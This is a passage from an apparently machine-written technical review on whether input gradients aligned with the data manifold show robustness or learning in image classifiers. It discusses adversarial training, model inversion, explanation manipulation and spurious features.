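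Score differences have a different problem. Ganz and colleagues found the two scores almost identical at low noise, so they used more noise, which makes the target approximate the ideal gradient for *noisy* images. A classifier with that gradient may be more robust simply because it ignores valid cues that the noise hides, as in the earlier example of two classes on parallel lines. Ganz and colleagues ruled out targets taken from adversarially trained networks because their argument would then be circular. A milder form of that objection applies to a diffusion model, because it learned its scores from noisy images.

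Three further targets would help separate these explanations:

| Control target | What it keeps | What robustness would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Score differences assigned to the wrong classes | Natural image structure | The gradient does not need the right class content |
| One fixed random pattern per class | Consistency across images | A steady gradient field is enough |
| A random tangent vector at each image | Tangent alignment | The surface matters more than the class |

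The comparison would be fair only if λ were adjusted so that every target reduced clean accuracy by the same amount. It should also include the length of ∇m relative to the lead m. If that ratio alone predicted accuracy under attack, the gradient's direction would matter only because changing it can shorten the gradient.

### Could the gradients mislead the attacker?

Most attacks follow gradients, so a defence can look strong only because its gradients are unhelpful to the attacker. One early defence, Jacobian Adversarially Regularized Networks, trains a classifier's input gradients to look like natural images. On RobustBench it had 93.8% accuracy on clean images but only 0.26% under AutoAttack, so image-like gradients do not guarantee robustness.

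Ganz and colleagues used AutoAttack for their main results. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists its four attacks. Two are versions of projected gradient descent, one of which uses a ratio of logit differences so that scaling up the logits cannot hide the gradient. The third searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. The fourth, Square Attack, uses only the network's outputs, not its gradients.

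Other results also suggest that the robustness is real. Doubling the permitted perturbation length to 1 lowered the score-trained ResNet-18's accuracy from 55.4% to 30.4%, as one would expect if the attack worked properly. The adversarially trained network fell further, to 18.8%, but it had trained only against perturbations of length 0.5. An attack that blurs the image without using gradients left the score-trained network with 51.5% accuracy and the adversarially trained one with 28.0%. Following the score-trained network's gradients also produces recognisable objects of the target class, so the gradients contain information that an attacker could use.

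These tests make it unlikely that misleading gradients explain the whole effect, but the percentages could still be too high. *RobustBench* asks for additional adaptive attacks, which are designed to exploit a particular defence. The alignment term controls gradients only at training images, so an adaptive attack could start from many points around a test image and average the gradients there, in case the gradient at the image itself is unusual.

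### Training the tangent fraction itself

None of these experiments trained the tangent fraction τ directly. Geyer, Bell and colleagues did so in *On The Relationship Between Data Manifolds and Adversarial Examples* (2023), using data with a known manifold. They projected MNIST digits onto 28 principal components, so all the images lie in a flat 28-dimensional subspace of the 784-dimensional pixel space, and the chance level for τ is 0.19. They then trained a small network on the usual loss plus a multiple of 1/τ.

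Training for alignment produced gradients slightly more aligned with the manifold than those of an adversarially trained network. But the network was only slightly more robust than the baseline and remained vulnerable to projected gradient descent, while adversarial training improved robustness much more. Geyer and colleagues say in their abstract that they demonstrate alignment improves robustness, but they also conclude that alignment does not imply robustness when the attack is nonlinear. They call the work preliminary and do not rule out a better way of training for alignment.

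The result is consistent with the linear example, where robustness grew with the tangent fraction because the tangent part of the gradient stayed fixed and the gradient was the same everywhere. A deep network need not meet either condition. Training can raise the tangent fraction by lengthening the tangent part, which does not move the boundary farther from the image. The gradient can also be aligned at every real image but change a short distance away, as with the earlier output s + 10t².

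Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues have evidence that this second condition matters. They also penalize the gradient norm only at natural images. A ResNet-50 trained this way had 6.8% accuracy under attack with the usual ReLU activations, whose slope changes abruptly, and 30.0% with a smooth activation function, close to the 32.6% from adversarial training. Controlling a gradient at the data seems to help much more when the gradient cannot change suddenly nearby.

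Aligned gradients also don't protect a network against changes along the manifold. The attacks on the projected digits could change each of the 784 pixels by up to 0.1, for a total Euclidean length of up to 2.8. Part of that change can lie in the subspace the digits were projected onto.

### Alignment and the recovery of private images

Peng and colleagues later trained for tangent alignment on photographs of faces, but to study privacy rather than robustness. In a model inversion attack, an attacker with access to a face-recognition network tries to reconstruct the face of a person in its private training set. The attacker searches a face generator's possible outputs for an image that the network strongly associates with that person. Each step of the search follows the network's loss gradient, and passing this gradient back through the generator removes its off-manifold component. Peng and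 colleagues therefore expected the attack to work better on networks with better-aligned gradients.

A face-recognition network was fine-tuned to lower the cross-entropy and raise the tangent fraction, using tangent spaces from Stable Diffusion's autoencoder. A reconstruction counted as successful if a separate classifier recognised the right person.

| Network | Tangent fraction | Test accuracy | Successful reconstructions |
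|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.175 | 96.5% | 77.9% |
| Model A | 0.253 | 94.9% | 79.7% |
| Model B | 0.339 | 93.8% | 80.8% |
| Model C | 0.406 | 91.8% | 69.7% |

Nearly doubling the tangent fraction raised the success rate by 2.8 points, even though the network became less accurate. Raising the fraction further lowered the success rate well below the standard network's. Peng and colleagues attribute this fall to the loss of accuracy. The rise supports their hypothesis, but it is small.

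Their training objective also allows the loophole in the logits, because they align only the *sum* of the logit gradients to save computation. They justify this with an inequality stating that the tangent fraction of the sum is never higher than the average of the separate fractions, but the inequality does not hold in general. If the data lie along the horizontal axis, the gradients (1, 10) and (1, −10) each have a tangent fraction of 0.10, but their sum, (2, 0), has a fraction of 1. Model B's loss gradients did become better aligned during the attack, so the training did more than align the sum.

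Peng and colleagues also improved the attack without retraining the network, by averaging the loss gradient over 50 altered copies of each image. For a ResNet-18 trained on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the attack's success rate rose from 86.1% to 88.4% when the copies contained noise, and to 91.3% when they were cropped, flipped or slightly rotated. Better alignment may explain the increase, but so may the fact that averaging steers the search away from images that fool the network only in one exact position. Neither experiment shows whether higher alignment makes a network harder to fool.

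### Where robustness on CIFAR-10 stands

Adversarial training still gives the best results on RobustBench, the standard leaderboard. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed all 186 adversarially trained models there, the newest of which date from 2024. The best CIFAR-10 model for perturbations of length 0.5 has 87.3% accuracy under attack and 95.5% on clean images. For changes of up to 8/255 per value, the best model has 75.3% under attack and 93.6% on clean images. Both models are much larger than the ResNet-18 that reached 55.4% and 24.0% with score differences, so the older ResNet-18 with 67.7% is a fairer comparison for the 55.4%.

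Alignment training also lowers clean accuracy more than robust training does. Bunzel compared each robust model with a standard network of the same or a similar architecture. Among the 20 CIFAR-10 models for perturbations of length 0.5, the average drop in clean accuracy was 3.5 points and the largest was 8.0. The ResNet-18 trained on score differences lost 15 points.

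## Does an aligned gradient show that a network has learned the structure of the data?

An aligned gradient does not by itself show that a network has learned the structure of the data. A network can classify new examples well without having aligned gradients, and alignment can result from some other effect of training. Some of these cases exist only in proofs, but others occur in trained networks.

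### Accurate networks with perpendicular gradients

Bordt and colleagues prove that a network can label every new example correctly even though almost half of its gradients are perpendicular to the data manifold. In two dimensions, the manifold in their proof is the outline of a square, with x₁ running from −0.5 to 0.5 and x₂ from 0 to 1. Its corners are slightly rounded to make it smooth. The label is the sign of x₁, and no data lie less than a small distance ε from x₁ = 0, so a gap separates the two classes.

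The network has one infinitely wide hidden layer and the largest possible margin. Its gradient is the same multiple of (1, 0) at every example. This vector is tangent to the top and bottom of the square and perpendicular to the left and right sides. In more dimensions, the proof uses a longer curve that mostly follows the edges of a hypercube, and half its length still runs in the x₁ direction.

The closest examples with different labels are 2ε apart, and the network's decision boundary at x₁ = 0 runs midway between them, so no classifier could guarantee correct labels under perturbations larger than ε. A classifier can therefore be as robust as the data allow and still have perpendicular gradients at half of the examples.

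Its average alignment can still look good. The tangent fraction is 1 on half the data and 0 on the rest, so the mean is 0.5. By comparison, chance is about 0.03 for a curve in 1,000 dimensions, and the standard network averaged only 0.31 on the generated digits. But the proof does not depend on the equal split. If the square were a rectangle 99 times as tall as it is wide, the same network would have tangent gradients at only 1% of the examples.

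The curve has only one tangent direction at each point, and on the vertical sides moving in that direction never changes the label, so the network's gradient there points across empty space towards the other class. A manifold of photographs, by contrast, has many tangent directions at each point, and some of them probably lead towards another class. The theorem shows that a good classifier need not have aligned gradients, but it doesn't show that image classifiers typically lack them.

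The standard face-recognition network that Peng and colleagues fine-tuned was 96.5% accurate, even though its estimated tangent fraction was close to chance. A low tangent fraction is therefore weak evidence that a network has failed to learn.

### The same predictions with a different gradient

Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, prove that a classifier's outputs on the data place no limit on its off-manifold gradient. Near the manifold, we can describe any input by its nearest manifold point s and its displacement n from that point. Given a classifier f and any smoothly varying choice of off-manifold vectors v(s), define

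F(s, n) = f(s) + v(s)·n.

On the manifold, n is zero, so F equals f. The off-manifold part of F's gradient there is v(s). For a curved manifold, the proof builds such a function on each small patch and blends these functions smoothly. The two-pixel classifiers with gradients (2, 2) and (10, −6) are a simple example. Their light logits differ by 8(x₁ − x₂), which is zero on every uniform image.

Wherever the gradient's tangent part is nonzero, a suitable v can give the gradient any tangent fraction above 0 and up to 1. Anders and colleagues focused on making the gradient look like a picture of their choice. They scale the gradients so that no entry exceeds 0.5 and show that the mean squared error can be as low as k/d. For the 144-dimensional surface fitted to CIFAR-10, k/d is 0.047, which still allows a typical error of 0.22 per entry. A geometric argument gives a stronger result. If the target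 picture has tangent fraction τ, lengthening the off-manifold part of the gradient brings the gradient's cosine with the target to about √(1 − τ²). For a random pattern on CIFAR-10, this cosine is 0.98.

They illustrate the danger with a bank that decides on loans from an applicant's gender and income, with weights of 0.9 and 0.1. The large weight on gender shows that the bank discriminates against women. The bank then adds a third input, taxes paid, which is always 0.4 times income, and adds 1,000 × (0.4 × income − taxes) to the score. This term is zero for every applicant, so no decision changes, but the weights are now 0.9 for gender, 400.1 for income and −1,000 for taxes. A gradient explanation now suggests that the bank bases its decisions only on income and taxes.

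Anders and colleagues did something similar to image classifiers trained on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. They trained a second network to reproduce an existing network's logits while making its own gradient map resemble a picture of the number 42. Similarity to the target reached about 0.8, where 1 means identical, and accuracy changed by about 0.2%. The manipulation also worked on test images. The second network had to match the logits themselves, so adding the same function to every logit could not have produced this result unless that function was close to zero at the training images.

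Their remedy is to project each explanation onto the tangent space. In the loan example, the weights become about 0.90, 0.09 and 0.03 for both classifiers, and the discrimination is visible again. For the two simpler image datasets, they estimated the tangent space by fitting a flat subspace to each image and its nearest neighbours. CIFAR-10 images were too far apart for this, so they used an autoencoder, which took about 48 hours on four graphics processors. The projected explanations of the original and manipulated networks looked alike. Training networks specifically to manipulate the projected explanations was much less successful.

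Besides taking computing time, projection removes the part of the gradient that determines how the network responds to inputs unlike its data. In the loan example, an error of 0.01 in the tax figure changes the manipulated classifier's score by 10, but the projected explanation does not show this. The unprojected tangent fraction does, falling from 0.999 to 0.0008. Projection is therefore suitable for questions about decisions on real data, but not for finding out whether a network is fragile.

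The networks manipulated to show a 42 may be poor evidence about ordinary networks, where such a pattern would not arise by accident, so they do not justify treating every gradient as suspect. But the theorem also covers the opposite change, in which v is zero and every classifier gets a tangent fraction of 1 without learning anything new about its data. Robust training pushes networks in this direction. Inferring learning from alignment therefore requires knowing how the network was trained, because its outputs on real images do not determine the size of the off-manifold component.

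### Gradients that resemble the image

A gradient can also look meaningful because it resembles the input. Etmann and colleagues begin with a classifier that returns the sign of ⟨x, z⟩, where z is a fixed weight vector. The distance from x to the decision boundary is

|⟨x, z⟩| / ‖z‖,

which is exactly their measure of input alignment. For this classifier, greater robustness *is* greater input alignment, whatever the data look like.

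An input gradient can resemble every training image even when the data have no manifold to follow and nothing that would help to classify a new image. For example, 25 images of pure static, each with 10,000 pixels and a random label of +1 or −1, are almost perpendicular to each other. The linear classifier with the largest margin therefore has a weight vector close to the sum of the images, each multiplied by its label. This vector is the classifier's input gradient. The size of its cosine with each image is about 1/√25, or 0.2, which is 20 times the typical value for a random vector.

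Etmann and colleagues extend the linear result to ReLU networks without bias terms, which are constants added inside the network. Doubling the brightness of an image doubles every logit of such a network. If g is the gradient of the difference between two logits, its alignment with the input equals a linear estimate of the distance to the boundary. Using this difference also avoids the problem that logits can change without affecting any prediction. With biases, the estimated distance and the alignment can differ by up to |β|/‖g‖, where β is the biases' contribution to the logit difference.

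The connection between robustness and input alignment was tested on 16 networks for MNIST and on a ResNet-50 fine-tuned for ImageNet with seven strengths of the gradient-norm penalty. On both datasets, the median alignment rose with the median robustness, though on MNIST it eventually levelled off. Across individual images, robustness and alignment were highly correlated on MNIST but showed no visible correlation on ImageNet.

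The median inner product between gradient and image was also close to zero on ImageNet, so the gradients pointed against the image about as often as towards it. The rise in alignment means only that the inner products spread further from zero in both directions. Smoother gradients might be enough to cause this, because photographs vary mostly on a coarse scale and a smoother gradient would tend to have a larger inner product, positive or negative, with *any* photograph. Pairing each gradient with a different photograph would show how much of the effect depends on the gradient's own image.

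Walker and colleagues identify conditions under which their extreme form of input alignment is optimal. In this form, which they call normal alignment, every gradient at a training example is parallel to the *input*. The name can mislead because "normal" usually means perpendicular to a surface, and whether the input is perpendicular to the manifold depends on the data. It is perpendicular if all images have the same length as vectors, as in the earlier example of a circle. If the data contain the same scenes at different exposures, the input is a tangent direction, because moving along it changes the exposure.

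Walker and colleagues call data sparse if a normal-aligned classifier can change its loss on each training example without changing its loss on the others. They write the output at each example x as Jx + b, where the rows of J are the gradients, and limit the combined squared size of J and b. Under this limit, the classifier with the lowest training loss is normal-aligned. A gradient of fixed length has the largest inner product with x when it is parallel to x, because any perpendicular part counts toward the limit without affecting the output at that example.

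A second theorem states that such a classifier also has the greatest possible local robustness if the offsets are small compared with the gradients. Neither theorem assumes a manifold, but both depend on how pixel values are represented, as input alignment always does.

This offers a rival explanation for what the gradient-norm penalty does. The penalty removes directions perpendicular to the manifold when examples lie densely on it, but removes everything perpendicular to each example when they are isolated. Walker and colleagues found that network size matters too, with larger networks becoming more normal-aligned when trained robustly on the same number of CIFAR-10 images.

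However, input alignment cannot explain everything about robust gradients. Steps parallel to a photograph change only its contrast and brightness, so they cannot add a new feature, such as a beak on a dog. The images that Santurkar and colleagues generated with robust classifiers contain features that the starting images lacked, so the gradients must have contained information about other classes. To test whether input alignment explains the higher tangent fraction of robust networks, one could remove each gradient's component along the image and measure the fraction again. If the robust networks' advantage disappeared, resemblance to the input would be the better explanation.

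Input alignment can increase as a network learns to generalise, so it is not simply a sign of memorisation either. Walker and colleagues trained a small transformer on modular addition, in which sums wrap around like hours on a clock. The sum of its output gradients became more aligned with the input as the network learned to solve problems outside its training set. Penalising gradient length also made several networks generalise sooner, reducing the average number of epochs needed from 2,070 to 329 on MNIST and from 265 to 166 on modular addition. Modular addition has no continuous manifold, so a network can evidently learn a rule and acquire structured gradients without one.

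### Tangent directions that are irrelevant or misleading

A gradient that lies in the tangent space could still point in a direction unrelated to the class, like the random tangent vector of Bordt and colleagues. Such a vector would fail a common sanity check, which tests whether an explanation changes when the network's weights are randomised. The typical cosine between a random tangent vector and any particular direction in a k-dimensional tangent space is 1/√k. For k = 144, this is 0.08, so a vector can lie entirely in the tangent space and still be almost perpendicular to the direction relevant to the class.

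An explanation method can also look better than it is on a common benchmark just by following the data. The benchmark removes the pixels that a method ranks as most important, retrains the network and measures how far accuracy falls. Bordt and colleagues ranked the pixels of their generated digits by how much each pixel's own direction lies in the tangent space. This ranking uses no classifier, yet it identified the informative pixels more accurately than any explanation method they tested. They point out that this ranking would fail if the images contained irrelevant objects, as in BlockMNIST.

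The tangent part of a trained network's gradient describes how the output changes between neighbouring real images, so in an accurate network it is usually related to the label. Shah and colleagues found that robust networks highlighted the BlockMNIST digit and suppressed the irrelevant block, which suggests that robust training removes some useless directions.

But the irrelevant block in BlockMNIST is unrelated to the label. A spurious feature predicts the label in the training data without being part of what defines the class. For example, most pictures of waterbirds have water in the background. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) shows that adversarial training can have the opposite effect on such features, making classifiers depend more on them.

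Their theory concerns linear regression with normally distributed inputs. The true output depends only on core features, but spurious features are correlated with them. The adversarial loss for weights θ increases with both the ordinary prediction error and ε‖θ‖, where ε is the size of the attack. If the attack's total length is limited, ‖θ‖ is the ordinary length of the weight vector. Spreading weight over several correlated features shortens this vector, so the best model uses the spurious features too. If the limit instead applies to each feature separately, the attacker can perturb the extra features without perturbing the others less, so spreading the weight helps only if the spurious features vary on a larger scale than the core ones.

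A small example shows the effect on alignment. Let the output be y = x₁, and let x₂ be a spurious feature whose correlation with x₁ is 0.8. Both features have variance 1, so the data form a cloud stretched along the diagonal. The table lists the weights that minimise the squared error plus λ‖θ‖². Adversarial training with a limit on the perturbation's total length gives a solution of the same form, where λ depends on the attack size.

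| Penalty λ | Weights (gradient) | Cosine with the diagonal | Share of squared length on the spurious feature | Error with the correlation intact | Error if x₂ becomes unrelated to x₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | 0.71 | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | (0.81, 0.14) | 0.82 | 3% | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| 1 | (0.40, 0.24) | 0.97 | 26% | 0.18 | 0.41 |

The gradient becomes more aligned with the main direction of the data because the classifier puts more weight on the spurious feature. If the correlation were perfect, the data would lie on the diagonal, and classifiers with gradients (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) would make the same predictions. The first gradient, which uses only the core feature, would have a tangent fraction of 0.71, while the second would have a tangent fraction of 1.

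Moayeri and colleagues tested 20 adversarially trained ImageNet networks, covering two architectures, two kinds of attack limit and five attack sizes for each. In one test, they pasted objects onto backgrounds from either the same class or random classes and measured the difference in accuracy. This difference was larger than the standard network's in nine of the ten networks trained with a limit on the attack's total length, but in only five of the ten trained with a limit on the change to each pixel value. Switching from same-class to random backgrounds lowered accuracy by a relative 18.9% in the most extreme network, compared with 9.7% in the standard ResNet-50.

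In a second test, the last layer of each network was retrained to tell landbirds from waterbirds, using data in which 95% of the birds appeared against their typical background. When the background was atypical, accuracy fell more than in the standard network for all ten networks trained with a limit on total length and for six of the ten trained with a limit per value.

They also compared accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs with accuracy on two altered datasets. Noise and blur, which leave the background correlation in place, lowered accuracy by roughly the same proportion in standard and robust networks. Photographs of household objects in unusual settings lowered accuracy more in the robust networks, but those photographs also show the objects from unusual angles, which makes this result harder to interpret.

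The evidence is strong for attacks with a limit on total length and weak for attacks with a limit per value, where five out of ten is no better than chance. None of these tests measured gradients, and Moayeri and colleagues mention perceptually aligned gradients only as a separate benefit of adversarial training. Still, adversarial training with a limit on total length also raised the tangent fraction in the experiments of Bordt and colleagues, so the same method can produce both better-aligned gradients and a greater dependence on backgrounds.

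Backgrounds seem to be part of the structure of the data, so if birds and water occur together, a network that connects them has learned something true about its training set. But this limits what alignment can be evidence for, because a gradient that follows the data also follows its accidental correlations, and nothing in the manifold distinguishes these from the features that define a class.

### How much one gradient can reveal

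A gradient describes only small changes to one input, so a network trained for aligned gradients can still be easy to attack, as Geyer and colleagues found. In ReLU networks, the output is exactly linear within small regions of the input space. Etmann and colleagues note that the region around an image usually ends before the decision boundary. But on both MNIST and ImageNet, they found that the distance to the boundary predicted by the gradient was highly correlated with the distance at which a strong attack succeeded. The gradient can therefore be useful well beyond the region where it is exact. But they trained all their networks with a gradient-norm penalty, which probably made the networks more nearly linear, so the result may not carry over to standard networks.

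The number of logits also limits how much of the manifold the gradients can cover. A CIFAR-10 classifier has ten logits, so its gradients at one photograph span at most ten directions, while the surface fitted to that dataset has 144 dimensions. Even if all ten gradients were perfectly tangent, they would leave out at least 134 of the directions in which the photograph can vary. The gradients at other photographs may cover other directions, and so may the gradients of hidden features, but a high average tangent fraction does not show that they do. Testing whether a network represents the whole tangent space would require examining its hidden layers.

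### Which inferences survive

A network's tangent fraction measures how sensitive it is along the manifold relative to off it, regardless of what the network has learned. If two networks give identical outputs throughout the manifold, the one with the higher fraction has a smaller off-manifold gradient, but neither has learned more about how labels vary along the data.

Alignment can support a stronger conclusion when combined with evidence about the network's predictions. If the predicted probabilities are correct everywhere along the manifold, the tangent part of the log-probability gradient must also be correct. If the tangent fraction is also high, the gradient contains little else, so it shows how the class probabilities change from one real image to the next. The predictions are then the evidence of learning, and alignment makes what the network has learned easier to see. Test accuracy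 alone is not quite enough to show that the tangent part is correct, because a network can classify separate images correctly and still have the wrong slope between them.

Generating recognisable images with a network's gradients is better evidence of learning than a high tangent fraction at a single image. To turn an image of a dog into a recognisable bird, a long series of gradients must contain consistent information about birds. Neither a random tangent vector nor a gradient that only resembles the starting image could do this. But the information may include background such as branches and sky, and it doesn't have to cover the full range of birds.

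Alignment alone does not show that a network generalises. Bordt and colleagues found that a network's gradients became related to the manifold even when it was trained on random labels. They propose alignment as a necessary condition for a good explanation, but even that condition is too strong if the surface used to measure alignment leaves out real cues. In the earlier example of two classes on parallel lines, the perfect classifier's gradient was mostly perpendicular to the lines, yet it correctly showed which feature separated the classes.
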